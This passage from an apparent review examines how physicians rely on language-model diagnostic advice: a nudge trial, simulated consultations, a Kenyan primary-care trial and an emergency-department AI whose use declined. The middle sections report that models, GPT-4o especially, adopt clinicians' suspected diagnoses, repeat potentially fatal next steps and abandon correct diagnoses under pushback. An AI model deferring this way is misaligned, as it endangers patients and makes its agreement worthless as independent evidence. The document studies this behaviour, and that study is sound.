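A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a possible remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups' recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw a nudge, a small change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices.

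The nudge had two parts. Physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light, based on the average of three language models from different families. A red light was a signal to look more closely at that recommendation, much as a low confidence score would be.

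Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). They received both parts of the nudge together, so the trial does not show which one helped. The rating for each case is the more likely cause, because Gurney and colleagues found that seeing an AI's record on similar cases improved decisions, but seeing its overall accuracy did not.

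Some of the gain may also have come from cases without errors. A green light could persuade a hesitant physician to accept good advice, which would reduce underreliance and raise the average without helping physicians catch more errors. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on each.

The nudge might work less well on errors that a language model makes on its own. The researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations, so other models could often have answered correctly and given them a low rating. When a model fails because a case is hard or unusual, models from other companies may make the same mistake and rate its answer highly. A trial with natural errors would be a fairer test.

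Neither trial shows how physicians behave in a conversation with an AI. In both, physicians could consult recommendations into which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors, and neither trial's summary mentions follow-up questions. According to Veeva's record of the second trial, physicians could "view" the recommendations. They seem mostly to have read prepared advice rather than conversed with ChatGPT. The nudge trial compared two ways of presenting that advice and did not test whether repetition had an effect.

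### AI models that adopt the physician's view

In conversation, unlike with prepared advice, a physician can bias the AI's answer. Lay people who could question an AI about loan decisions received a fixed verdict from a separate model. But a physician who discusses a patient with a chatbot usually mentions a suspected diagnosis, and the chatbot may then repeat it as its own.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in simulated consultations. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran several models with different amounts of reasoning, which made 21 configurations.

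In one condition, the model saw only the case description and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. In another, it also saw a list of diagnoses and next steps that expert physicians had considered. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the physician. Each configuration answered each case 20 times per condition.

| At least three items in common with the experts | Case description only | With the experts' list |
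|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 65.8% of simulations | 93.5% |
| Next steps | 20.3% | 53.8% |

In this comparison, showing the models the experts' list once, without any discussion, was enough to bring their answers closer to it. The same happened when Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the answers that real physicians had written in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The share of simulations in which GPT-4o's list and the physicians' list had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3 to 79.4 percent. This supports the suspicion, raised by that trial's transcripts, that the physicians' answers had influenced the AI.

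Moving towards an expert's view can be useful. The experts' lists always contained the right diagnosis, and the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often after receiving the lists. Some of this gain may come from better reasoning and some is probably copying, but the study's design cannot separate the two.

The models do worse when the physician is wrong. Lopez and colleagues removed the right diagnosis from the lists and replaced the next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced physician might make. The models then included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

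Some models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had rated how much harm each bad next step could do. Of the potentially fatal steps, GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent at least once in 20 attempts and 29.6 percent in more than half of its attempts. A physician who sees a proposed test or treatment repeated in the AI's plan may take this as confirmation, even though the AI would not have suggested it on its own.

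### How much an AI's change of mind is worth

Lopez and colleagues also simulated arguments. They first asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. A scripted physician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The share of wrong choices that the model corrected corresponds to RAIR, and the share of right choices that it kept corresponds to RSR, except that here the AI receives the advice.

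The results allow an estimate of what a physician learns when the AI gives in. Suppose that the two disagree at first, that one of them is right, and that the physician is right half the time. Let c be the share of cases in which the model switches to a right diagnosis and w the share in which it switches to a wrong one. After a switch,

chance that the physician is right = c ÷ (c + w)

| Model | Switched to right diagnosis (c) | Switched to wrong diagnosis (w) | Chance that the physician is right after a switch |
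|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 80% |

When GPT-4o switches to a physician's answer, the physician learns almost nothing about whether that answer is right, because the model would have switched either way. A switch by GPT-5 with reasoning is better evidence, but this model seldom switches even when the physician is right. If it does not switch, the chance that the physician is right falls only from 50 to about 44 percent. These figures are rough, because the cases the models got wrong were probably harder than the ones they got right. But they show why an AI's agreement after a discussion should not count as an independent second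 opinion.

GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis more often when the physician gave reasons for the wrong one (45.7 percent of cases) than when the physician only asserted it (16.5 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often when given reasons (42.9 percent) than when given none (73.9 percent). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons more critically but treat a bare claim as the judgement of an authority, though they did not test this explanation.

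A physician can avoid some of this influence by asking for the AI's diagnosis before revealing their own. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that give in easily. But the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that people who see the AI's advice first are more likely to be misled by it. A physician can address both concerns by writing down a diagnosis privately and then asking the AI without mentioning it, so that neither influences the other's first answer.

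Admitting uncertainty also helped. When the physician's notes began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to bad lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became slightly more accurate than it was alone. All three kept the benefit of good lists. Physicians who are confidently wrong would probably not add such a statement, so an automatic instruction to the model may be more dependable. Lopez and colleagues tested an instruction saying that the user was an inexperienced clinician, and it prevented most of the loss in accuracy in these three models.

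The simulations show that the AI's agreement is weak evidence, but not how much physicians rely on it, because they included no physicians who could react to the AI's answers. They tested arguments made to the AI rather than explanations from it, and did not test repeated use by the same person.

### Advice during real consultations

Researchers know the right diagnosis in written cases and can plant errors, but in a clinic they often do not know which diagnosis was right and cannot ethically plant dangerous errors. Studies of clinical practice therefore tend to measure whether clinicians open the AI tool, what they write in the patient's record and how patients fare.

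*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. Clinical officers, who treat patients there but are not physicians, worked with or without help from a language model. The help appeared safe but did not significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days. This result concerns the whole system of care, so it does not show how often clinicians followed right or wrong advice.

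A separate analysis by Agweyu and colleagues comes closer to measuring reliance. It resembles the two-stage design in that it compared clinicians' initial notes with the final documentation, in almost 1,500 encounters. Reviewers judged that the language model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations (58 percent) appeared in the final documentation. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of all encounters, so they were not accepting everything the model recommended.

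The 58 percent may overstate how often the AI misled clinicians, because the AI may have repeated mistakes already in the notes it read, as the models in the simulations did. The advice also did some good. In 118 encounters, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the initial ones, compared with 67 encounters with harmful additions or repetitions. However, these counts do not measure whether the harms avoided were as serious as those introduced.

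Clinicians can also stop consulting the AI, but researchers cannot observe this in experiments that display advice for every case. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of Shaked, a system that combines several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency department units, only one of which had the system. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

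According to Yesil, use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study period, and each additional hour on shift multiplied the odds that a physician would open it by 0.72 (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). Starting from 68 percent at the beginning of a shift, that ratio implies

| Hours into the shift | Implied use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 8 | 13% |

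A fall over four weeks could mean that the novelty wore off or that physicians had learned when the system was useful, while a fall over a shift resets at the start of the next shift. The two figures in the summary could also partly describe the same change, since the table shows that five hours on shift would be enough to produce a drop from 68 to about 30 percent.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue, but the reported figures do not establish the cause. Later in a shift, physicians may have more patients waiting or may be following up patients whose diagnosis they already know. Physicians were also more likely to use the system for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98), which suggests they opened it when they thought it would be useful.

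The trial provides evidence about how often physicians opened the system under real working conditions, but not about overreliance or underreliance on its advice. A tired physician might open the system less often but accept its answers with less scrutiny, and a record of use alone would show only the first change. The trial also did not compare explanation formats or randomise hours on shift, so it did not isolate the effect of repeated advice.

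The lower use may help explain why the system made no measurable difference to the time patients spent in the department, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.077). Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports larger benefits at the same hospital, Rambam in Haifa, where the developers say Shaked cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The developers' figures cover six months of use rather than four weeks, but the article describes no comparison group.
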